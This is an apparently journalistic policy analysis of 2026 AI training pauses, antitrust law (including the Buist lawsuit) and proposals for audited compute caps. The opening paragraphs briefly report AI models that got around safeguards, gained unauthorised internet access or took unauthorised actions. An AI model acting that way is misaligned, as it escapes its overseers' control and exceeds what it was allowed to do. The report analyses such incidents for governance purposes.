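OpenAI acted first, pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. In September it also delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

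Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own at the start of September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved some teams to security work, and that each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. These criteria made the pause better defined than most because they set a condition for ending it. But rivals learned of the pause only afterwards, too late to match it.

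On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay that no incident had prompted. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. Raschka's measure put the best open-weight model 93 days behind in early December, and six weeks is nearly half of that.

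The real loss of ground is probably smaller, because research continues during the wait, which is also Lifland's objection to delaying runs alone. Investors didn't rush to sell on the news. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although one day's trading in a newly listed company proves little.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait delays this research by less than 14 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, they do in 14 days what would have taken 11.7 days with the new model, so they lose a little over two days. If it would double their speed, they lose seven days. The delay is therefore longest when AI contributes most to research, which is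 when slowing recursive self-improvement is most useful. The wait also gives the company time to test a model before using it to build its successor.

Amodei presents the waiting period as a small first step towards a legal speed limit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. A speed limit would stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement. Under the fifth principle, pacing, the government could block the training or deployment of models that crossed a capability threshold unless safety and security had improved to match. Any federal law would be a minimum that states could exceed. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how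 far AI may surpass human intelligence.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and he defends staying at the front as what he calls a race to the top. He argues that a company that behaves responsibly attracts better recruits, and that rivals copy it to compete for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that this is still a race. He argues that Anthropic induces other companies to push towards superintelligence by doing so itself to lead by example, and he considers the standard of safety at Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, which Mowshowitz grants it sometimes does.

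The two disagree mostly about how safe Anthropic's practices are, and the delay can't settle that. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will give something up. What OpenAI and Google do with their next runs will show whether Anthropic's example works.

### What a competitor could check

The table describes each commitment as a rival would see it. It leaves out the June call and the employees' statement because neither included a promise of restraint.

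| Commitment | What an outsider could observe | Who checks it | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in August and September | Announcements, and perhaps later release dates | OpenAI | Damage to reputation |
| Anthropic's summer pause | An announcement after the event | Anthropic, using its own exit criteria | Damage to reputation |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Published reports, with notice of important redactions | The evaluators, who can say if access falls short | Bad publicity; evaluators could leave |
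| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Whether any evaluator confirms having access | Nobody until they arrive | Damage to reputation |
| The accord: safety teams, auditors and controls | Whether each company names an auditor and publishes a timetable | Auditors the companies hire, and board committees | None now; a later law could add one |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining until January | The announcement, then a release date months later | Embedded evaluators could, if Anthropic shows them its training schedule | Damage to reputation; possibly a shareholder lawsuit |
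| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Almost nothing, since only the company knows when the 14 days begin | Embedded evaluators, on the same condition | Damage to reputation |

Release dates are poor evidence of when training began. If Anthropic secretly began pretraining in December, the model might come out a few weeks early, but rivals don't know when it was due. An evaluator inside the company could do much better. METR published its assessment covering October on 5 November, and at that speed it could expose an early start before a run of a month or two had finished. Amodei says the evaluators' role includes verifying that a company keeps its commitments, so it should cover both the delay and the waiting period.

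The penalties are weaker than the checks. Anthropic has been a listed company since 19 November, and shareholders could perhaps sue if it had knowingly lied about the delay. They would have a much weaker case if it simply changed its mind and said so. Competitors would have no case either way, because Anthropic made no promise to them.

### Whether the companies have an agreement

The US AI companies have no agreement with one another to slow down. In an agreement, each party limits itself because the others do, and if one breaks the terms, the others are released or have some remedy. Anthropic's delay will end when Anthropic is satisfied with its safety work, regardless of what OpenAI is training by then. OpenAI's pauses followed its own security failures. Google could start its largest training run ever without breaking a promise to either company, even though Hassabis endorsed Amodei's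 direction.

The accord comes closest, because rivals signed the same document and accepted the same deadlines. But it covers audits and internal controls, so a company could meet every deadline while training as fast as its chips allow.

The public statements may still partly substitute for an agreement. Each leader now knows that the others claim to want a slower pace, and in an assurance game this knowledge can make restraint the better choice. But for a company to be confident that its rivals are slowing down, they would also have to say by how much and for how long, and let evaluators confirm it on a schedule that others can see. Altman has said that OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety, but a joint limit on training is legally riskier than separate safety work. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination would need government support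 for legal reasons, and an antitrust suit over the slowdown has since been filed.

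## Antitrust law and the lawsuit over the slowdown

US antitrust law punishes competitors who agree to produce less, and a joint limit on training could count as such an agreement. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business) over a pact they believe the companies made. Even if the suit fails, it gives the companies' lawyers a reason to oppose the precise, checkable promises that would reassure a rival.

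### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. A company that decides on its own to stop training doesn't violate it, even if it hopes others will follow.

Competitors can make an agreement without signing anything or even meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, with all eight names on it. The operator asked them to set a minimum ticket price at cinemas that showed their films after the first run. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed the request with one another. The Supreme Court still found an agreement, because each distributor went along with the plan knowing that it needed the others to do the same.

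Plaintiffs need more than similar behaviour, though. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territory. The Supreme Court threw the case out because each company had good reasons of its own not to enter the others' territory. Since then, plaintiffs have needed facts that make an agreement plausible before they can demand a defendant's internal documents.

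Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for instance by raising prices or lowering quality. The defendants may answer that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can then try to show that a less restrictive arrangement would bring the same benefit. Under the per se rule, however, courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, the division of markets and limits on output, without asking about motives or effects, because they are almost always harmful.

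Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause looks much like a deal between rivals to hold back new products. A court might therefore condemn it per se. The per se rule has exceptions, even for output limits. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a cap on televised college football games, because teams can't run a league without agreeing on some things. The NCAA still lost. AI companies would find it harder to claim this exception, since each can sell a model without its rivals' help.

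### Buist v. Anthropic

The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent all other paying subscribers in the United States. They sued in the federal court for the Northern District of California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want a jury trial, an injunction and treble damages (three times the subscribers' losses).

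The complaint in *Buist* relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with none of the secret meetings or leaked emails that antitrust plaintiffs usually look for. The plaintiffs write that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. Three days after the essay, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

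Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, and Altman answered that OpenAI needn't wait for one. According to Stan, the plaintiffs also treat the request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. The request seems weak evidence, since the law should encourage companies to ask about it before acting. Altman's reply is better evidence, but only if the work he wanted to begin included limits on pace. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes him as referring to "the work of providing this confidence", which could mean only shared safety checks.

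The alleged harm is that subscribers will get less for their money if AI improves more slowly "than competition would otherwise produce". Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month and slower progress makes each subscription worth 5% less. They would lose a total of $10 million a month, and treble damages would make that $30 million. Calculating the 5% would require an expert to estimate how good the models would have been without the pact.

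*Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach* (So, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs support each company's freedom to slow down independently for safety reasons, and don't object to the companies lobbying for regulation or asking for an antitrust exemption. They complain that the companies took a shortcut by substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability".

### How the companies could defend themselves

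No ruling in the case has been reported yet. The first important one would normally be on a motion to dismiss, where the companies could argue that they never made an agreement. None of the replies to Amodei named a limit or a date. *Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs because Amodei, like the cinema operator, openly invited competitors to join a plan that depended on all of them. But the distributors in that case then imposed the prices. The AI companies' known pauses fit the theory less well because OpenAI's August pause came before the essay, and both that pause and Anthropic's summer pause followed security incidents. SpaceXAI has the easiest defence, since Musk's endorsement was three words long and Lehane's statement didn't mention the company.

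Anthropic delayed pretraining after the plaintiffs filed their lawsuit. The plaintiffs might cite the delay as Anthropic carrying out the pact, though the delay doesn't depend on what any rival does.

The companies could also invoke the right to petition the government. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railways had campaigned for laws that would hurt lorry companies, and the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't apply to attempts to influence legislation. That protects much of Amodei's essay, but it wouldn't protect a private deal to slow down while the companies waited for a law.

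Proving harm may be the plaintiffs' biggest problem. They sued six days after the alleged offer, too soon for any chatbot to have got worse. METR's later finding that Anthropic had sped up makes harm harder to show. The plaintiffs could reply that Anthropic would have moved even faster without the pact, but they would have to prove it.

If the case survives, the plaintiffs could demand emails, board papers and training schedules, which might show whether the several weeks of joint work concerned safety tests or release dates. The prospect of such demands can by itself discourage cooperation. Felstead writes that a company's general counsel has to consider years of litigation, further class actions and suits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal authorities choose not to.

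### Whether safety can justify a joint limit

The hardest precedent for the companies is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The judges explained that a court applying the rule of reason considers only how a restraint affects competition. It can't accept the argument that competition itself is harmful, because Congress has already decided that question.

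The argument for pacing is similar to the engineering society's. Amodei and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* say that competition pushes companies to build dangerous systems faster than they can make them safe. Felstead sees some room to distinguish AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't party to any transaction. The size of the harm is different, but a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the society still lost its case.

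The Court did accept in *Professional Engineers* that some ethical rules can promote competition in a profession, and that judges should weigh those under the rule of reason. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (2021) builds on this by proposing that AI engineers, as a profession, adopt an ethical rule against engineering AI unsafely, much as doctors and other engineers have their own codes. The paper claims only that there is a "colorable argument" (a plausible one) for using the rule of reason, and doesn't predict that the agreement would survive it. Part of the argument is that such an ethical rule wouldn't directly affect price or output. That is reasonable for a ban on careless methods, but a cap on the size of training runs is much closer to a limit on output.

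A safety measure is more likely to survive an antitrust challenge if it also makes the market work better. Customers can't easily tell whether a model is safe, so shared safety tests could help them compare products and make them more willing to buy. A joint delay gives them no new information and makes them wait longer for a better product.

### Car makers that held back cleaner technology

Two older disputes show that competitors can face antitrust action for agreeing to slow technology, even when the agreement doesn't cover prices. In January 1969, the US Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had conspired to hold back devices that reduce air pollution from cars. According to the government, they had shared patents so that none could profit from being first, and had agreed to install new devices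 only on a common date.

The companies settled that October without admitting anything. Their consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement, barred them from conspiring to delay the devices and from exchanging confidential research about them. Since there was no trial, the case didn't establish that the conduct was illegal.

The European Commission went further in July 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over the cleaning of diesel exhaust. The three groups used a system that injects a fluid called AdBlue to remove nitrogen oxides. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, they agreed on the size of the fluid tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required. All three admitted taking part. It was the Commission's first cartel decision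 based entirely on a restriction of technical development.

Unlike the car makers, who held back a technology that protected the public, AI companies would be holding back one that may endanger it. *Professional Engineers* limits how far an American judge could take this difference into account. European law prohibits agreements that limit technical development, but it allows some that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. An AI company could argue that safer progress qualifies, but it would have to persuade a regulator that a slowdown still promotes technical progress.

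Daimler reported the diesel cartel and so avoided a fine of about €727 million. The US government offers similar leniency to the first member of a cartel to confess. A secret slowdown pact among AI companies would therefore be unstable, because a company could be better off reporting it than keeping to it or cheating on it.

The Commission told the car makers that they could lawfully standardise the AdBlue filler neck, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop software to control the dose. Shared safety tests for AI models resemble those projects more than they resemble the agreement on tank sizes, which the Commission objected to.

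### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett tried to design a joint slowdown with such problems in mind in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
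4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes when the developers meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways companies could pause: voluntarily under public pressure, by signing an agreement with one another, by hiring the same auditor, or because the law required it.

Felstead's analysis shows that the legal risk rises with the strength of the companies' commitment to each other. Voluntary pausing raises little concern because each company decides for itself, but no company can rely on its rivals to pause too. A signed agreement between the companies is much more reliable, but it carries the greatest risk of being condemned as per se illegal. With a shared auditor, each company signs a separate contract to be tested and to pause if the auditor says so. Felstead considers this more defensible but not safe, since one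 company's failed test would still stop another company's work. The cinema operator in *Interstate Circuit* also dealt with each distributor separately, and the Supreme Court still found a conspiracy. A law requiring pauses would largely remove the antitrust risk.

Felstead lists commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection as the features that would make a pause work, and notes that they would also prove to a court that an agreement existed and what its terms were. For example, an auditor's log showing that four companies stopped training on the same day would assure each company that the others had complied, but someone suing them could use it as strong evidence. The companies also couldn't count on a court to enforce the agreement, because courts generally won't enforce an illegal contract. In repeated-game terms, the only remedy for a breach might be to start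 racing again.

### The request for an exemption

Congress can exempt an agreement from antitrust law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The request goes further than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. In the week of the lawsuit, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that some senators had already tried to get an exemption through Congress.

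The administration calls the request "moat-digging", meaning building barriers to protect a business from competitors. Trump has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and suggest how to organise safety talks without an exemption.

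"Moat-digging" is an odd description of a slowdown that binds only the leaders, since it would give everyone behind them time to catch up. The term fits better if the limits also bind smaller companies, or if the leaders control who may join. A simpler reason for suspicion is that frontier companies spend billions of dollars on research because their rivals do. An agreement to spend less could raise all their profits while customers kept paying the same price, even if the companies sincerely wanted it for safety.

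In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, convened a panel of antitrust specialists, most of whom also opposed an exemption. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes one who warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". One example is *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with some 230 recruits to keep plastic pipe out of its code, and won the vote 394 to 390. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying.

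Many of the Chamber's panel instead wanted the antitrust agencies to issue guidance, which is easier to change than a statute. One panelist, citing *Professional Engineers*, thought even guidance shouldn't let safety benefits outweigh harm to competition. Another said the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to keep AI safe, and called for regulation in advance. Felstead, who favours legal protection for safety work, also rejects a general exemption.

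### Lawful routes

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already do more safety work together than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably true of testing and of sharing information about threats, but companies have fewer options when they want to limit training together.

| Route | Could it cover a joint limit on training? | Main weakness |
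|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | No, only a company's own limit | Rivals have promised nothing |
| Standard-setting | Probably not; it suits shared tests and reporting | A standard that sets a ceiling or a date resembles an output limit |
| Business review letter | Only if the Justice Department were willing | Subscribers and states could still sue |
| Government-sponsored voluntary agreement | Possibly, with the president's approval | This White House has opposed a slowdown |
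| Statutory exemption | Yes, if Congress included limits on development | Companies could still decide not to slow down |
| Law that compels a slowdown | Yes, without any agreement between companies | It reaches only companies under US law |

A company that acts alone still has to be careful about what it says. In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Conditional offers can create antitrust risk even if nobody accepts them. In 2010, the FTC accused the van rental company U-Haul of inviting its competitor Budget to raise prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors, and U-Haul settled. Only the FTC can bring this kind of case, so Ferguson's opinion of the companies' motives could matter. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, raises a similar concern about OpenAI's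 charter, which commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that is close to building human-level AI. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting a competitor would presumably require the competitor's consent.

Competitors already share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, though SpaceXAI isn't a member, according to Just Security, an online law journal. OpenAI and Anthropic also evaluated each other's publicly released models in 2025. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) suggests that fear of regulators may have kept unreleased models out of that exercise, and warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing and pooled resources even when they are clearly beneficial.

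The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research. Courts judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that register them pay only actual damages if they lose. But the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress amend it to allow restrictions tied to a specific danger, with a time limit and a review. This exemption would be much narrower than the one the companies reportedly want. It could cover a pause triggered by a failed test, but it wouldn't obviously cover a permanent speed limit.

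The agencies could help without Congress by issuing new guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew the old ones in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and in February 2026 asked the public what new ones should contain. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) asked for favourable treatment for safety standards that are open to all. It also wanted a general safe harbour for collaborators with a combined market share of up to 20%, but the leading AI companies together almost certainly have far more. New guidelines would describe how the agencies intend to enforce the law, but they wouldn't bind a court hearing a case like *Buist*.

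Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge the plan. The letter doesn't protect them from private suits. Just Security notes that the process often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent danger, although in 2020 the department promised to answer requests about the Covid response within seven days. It could presumably answer as quickly about a slowdown if it wanted one to succeed.

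White House approval alone doesn't give competitors antitrust immunity, so signing the White House Accord wouldn't protect a side agreement on training. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies said that officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to keep petrol prices high, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity.

The Defense Production Act offers a formal way to get an agreement among competitors approved. If the president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement, overseen by the attorney general and the FTC chair. Companies that follow it have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment. Using it to limit production would be new, but a president who regarded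 uncontrolled AI as a threat to national defence could try.

A law requiring the slowdown would avoid the antitrust problem most completely, because companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (*Reason* magazine, 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It hasn't become law. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress. The speed limit that Amodei wants Congress to pass would avoid the antitrust problem in the same way but restrict AI development much less.

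A mandatory limit also makes checking easier to arrange. Each company could report its training to a government agency that can demand records and impose fines, and none would have to show its figures to a rival. That matters because exchanging information can violate antitrust law even without any agreement on prices, as ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, points out.

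## Audited reports of how each company uses its compute

A government agency can demand a company's compute figures, but those figures are useful only if every company measures the same things and someone checks the results. In November 2026, three members of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed a common method called verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). Lifland made the general case for it. A week later, Dean and Larsen published a design and proposed a cap on research compute that the disclosures would help enforce. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they write that they aren't very confident in any single detail.

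### From a log of jobs to a public report

Each company would log every job on its chips, including the chip-hours used, the type of chip, and who started the job. For research, the log would also identify the code and datasets. For inference, it would record which model ran and how much text it processed. If an AI agent launched a job, the entry would link to that agent, so an auditor could trace a chain of automated work back to its start. The log would leave out some customers' conversations, because AI companies promise those customers not to keep them.

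The company would then convert all the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sort the jobs into categories, partly by hand and partly with AI. It would also estimate how many chips sat idle because they were spare, broken or newly installed. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company, before and after a cap.

| Use of compute | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
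| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer service that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The uncapped company uses 79% of its compute for purposes other than serving customers, which is realistic. In one frontier company's 2026 accounts, such purposes made up at least 73% of compute spending, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026).

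Under the cap, most of the freed compute goes to paying customers, which may make the idea easier to accept. Leicht notes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has suggested moving some of Meta's compute from research to inference.

Every two weeks, the company would publish the share of its compute that went to each category, its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from the "other research" category, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If mislabelled capabilities projects used 5% of the compute in that category, a sample of 30 would include at least one with probability 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. If they used 10%, the probability would be 96%. But readers would still have to recognise the project from a description the company wrote.

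*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) rates the distribution of compute as one of the easier things for a company to track. It suggests that governments collect the figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Confidential reports would protect trade secrets, but a rival couldn't tell from an industry total which company had exceeded a cap, and would have to trust the agency collecting the figures to find out.

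### What a 15% cap would do

Disclosure alone doesn't limit anything, since a company could keep reporting 64% every fortnight. Dean and Larsen therefore propose capping capabilities research at 15% of compute. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself) by a year.

Under Greenblatt's formula, cutting research compute from 64% to 15% would at first slow software progress to at most about 52% of its former speed.

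However, the cap limits only the share of compute that goes to research, so research compute can still grow as a company buys more chips. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's chips triple every year, its research compute returns to its old level after log(64/15)/log(3) = 1.32 years, or about 16 months. The next table sets the company's total compute at 100 on the day the cap begins.

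| Months under the cap | Total compute | Research at 64% | Research at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 64 | 15 |
| 12 | 300 | 192 | 45 |
| 16 | 433 | 277 | 65 |
| 24 | 900 | 576 | 135 |

If chips keep tripling and the company keeps its researchers, a 15% cap can't delay any milestone by more than this recovery time of about 16 months. After 16 months, the company has as much research compute as it had just before the cap, and it has made some progress in the meantime. From then on it can do at least as well as an uncapped company could have done 16 months earlier. Halving the cap to 7.5% would add less than eight months to the maximum delay.

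Gan's model shows how much of the limit a company might actually lose. It assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so a company with a constant research share doubles its speed every year. Without a cap, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything. For a cut from 64% to 15%, the time in years, T, follows from

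2^T − 1 = (2^1.5 − 1)/√(15/64).

T is 2.26 years, or 27 months, so the cap causes a nine-month delay. With this faster chip growth, the upper limit on the delay is just under 13 months.

Dean and Larsen's estimate of a one-year delay is therefore plausible, but it is close to the most that a constant 15% share could achieve. The delay depends on how fast companies add chips, how strongly progress depends on compute, and whether companies comply. It also depends on when the explosion would otherwise come, because a company already close to it loses less time. Members of the AI Futures Project gave median dates for fully automated coding ranging from 2027 to 2030.

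Dean and Larsen think a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement. Lifland and colleagues had pointed out in August that a constant share adds most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. They would rather the time came later, when going too fast is more dangerous and AI systems could help more with safety research.

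A longer slowdown would have to restrict the growth of research compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which the length of tasks AI can complete grows half as fast if compute grows half as fast. To keep research compute constant while the fleet triples each year, the cap would have to fall from 15% of the fleet's compute to 5% after one year and 1.7% after two. Capping research at a fixed number of chip-hours would achieve this more simply.

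A fixed compute allowance might become stricter over time. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 improvements to pretraining and found that the compute needed to develop the more demanding ones doubled each year. If that continues, a fixed allowance would be enough for half as many of these improvements each year as the year before, whereas a constant share of a fleet that triples annually would be enough for more.

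If each company had a fixed allowance of research compute, the parties would have to agree on how much each one gets. Capping the share of its compute that each company can spend on research avoids that argument. The company with the most chips would keep its advantage if all its competitors accepted the cap, but could lose it if only some did. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading US company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which may make its research 1.9 times faster. If the Chinese company did not accept the cap and spent 64% of its compute on research, a US company capped at about 18% would have the same amount of research compute, and one capped at 15% would have less.

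A 15% cap also wouldn't stop frontier training runs. OpenAI's fleet, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, supplies 571 million chip-hours in two weeks. Fifteen per cent of that is 86 million, and a run of 10^26 operations needs only 69 million. A run ten times as large would take 113 days on 15% of the fleet, compared with 27 days on 64%, and would leave no research compute for experiments. The cap would therefore slow large runs and make them displace more of the company's other research, but it wouldn't set a maximum size for them.

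### What auditors would check

An auditor would need to confirm that the log covers all the company's chips, that the entries describe what the chips did, and that the company put the jobs in the right categories. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes clear that even if the declared uses add up to nearly all the compute, this rules out a large undeclared job only in the clusters the auditor examined.

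The sums can fail to match for innocent reasons. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that a company declares as 10^25 operations, although the chips did 1.5 × 10^25 because they repeated some calculations to save memory. The declaration would then omit a third of the chips' work. Logging chip-hours helps because the job occupies the chips whether or not the declaration counts the repeated calculations, but the auditor still has to judge whether the hours are reasonable for the job described.

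Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to enforce a slowdown. A company gains little by falsifying reports that have no consequences, but it could gain a lot under a binding cap. A company that reported spending 15% of its compute on the capped work but actually spent 30% would make progress about 37% faster than an honest rival with the same labour and total compute, according to Greenblatt's formula. The auditor also starts from a database that the company built.

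Two of the loopholes that worry Dean and Larsen most are using compute outside the company and doing capabilities research under another label. A company could do either without lying outright, so Dean and Larsen recommend that each report explicitly state that the company isn't doing these things. Executives would then have to make a false statement to continue.

Dean and Larsen predict that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error in a company's disclosure to about 6%, even if the company had strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%. Its research would then be about 16% faster than the cap intends, and most of the slowdown would remain. If it means 6% of the reported share, the true figure would be at most about 16%, which would make little difference.

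An error of 6% of total compute would be a much bigger problem for an agreement that banned particular runs, because a company with a fleet the size of OpenAI's could hide a run of 10^26 operations within that error every month. Embedded evaluators could help reduce the error if companies gave them the compute records, and technical checks on the chips could reduce it further.

### Telling capabilities research from safety research

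The hardest thing for an auditor to decide is often what a project is for. For example, research that stops a model from cheating on its training tasks makes the model more trustworthy, but it also makes training more effective, because the model can no longer earn high scores without learning the skill. Dean and Larsen would count this as capabilities research despite its safety benefit.

Westover and Sheffield argue that a definition should cover enough that restricting those activities would substantially slow AI progress, even after companies relabel or adjust their work to avoid it. Reasonable experts should also largely agree on how to classify a given project, even if they disagree about how useful it is. Projects that need little compute can be ignored. If auditors find the boundary too difficult, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow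 product development.

Counting doubtful projects as capabilities research makes cheating harder, but it could hurt safety. A safety project that counts toward the cap has to compete for compute with projects that could improve products, and a company may well cut the safety project first.

To get round the problem, Lifland and colleagues proposed in August that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research, and publish the code and results of that research. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work. A company that used its safety compute for capabilities research would pay for all of that research but share the benefit with its competitors.

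If companies have to publish their safety research, they might do it on models that differ from the ones they actually build, to avoid revealing their best algorithms. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a minimum of 5%, let auditors approve exceptions to publication, and raise the minimum later. They project that the 25% of compute spent on published research would still help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, doubling the effect of the 5% left for capabilities research.

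How much the boundary matters depends on whether the aim is to slow capabilities or to put more compute into safety research. In Gan's main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers this to 51% without slowing capabilities. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by less than one percentage point more. These probabilities depend on assumptions about risk and how much safety research achieves, so they are weak evidence against a cap. But they suggest that a company shouldn't give nearly all of the freed compute to customers. Dean and Larsen's example moves 46 percentage points away from capabilities, of which 32 go to customers and only seven to other research.

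### Whether waiting periods need the same accounts

Lifland compares pacing proposals by asking whether the limit is conditional, which safeguards it requires, which inputs to AI research it restricts, and what someone has to verify. The table applies these questions to four proposals.

| Proposal | Conditional? | Required safeguards | Restricted input | What auditors must verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
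| 15% cap on capabilities research | No | None | Research compute | Every chip, and how the company divided its time |
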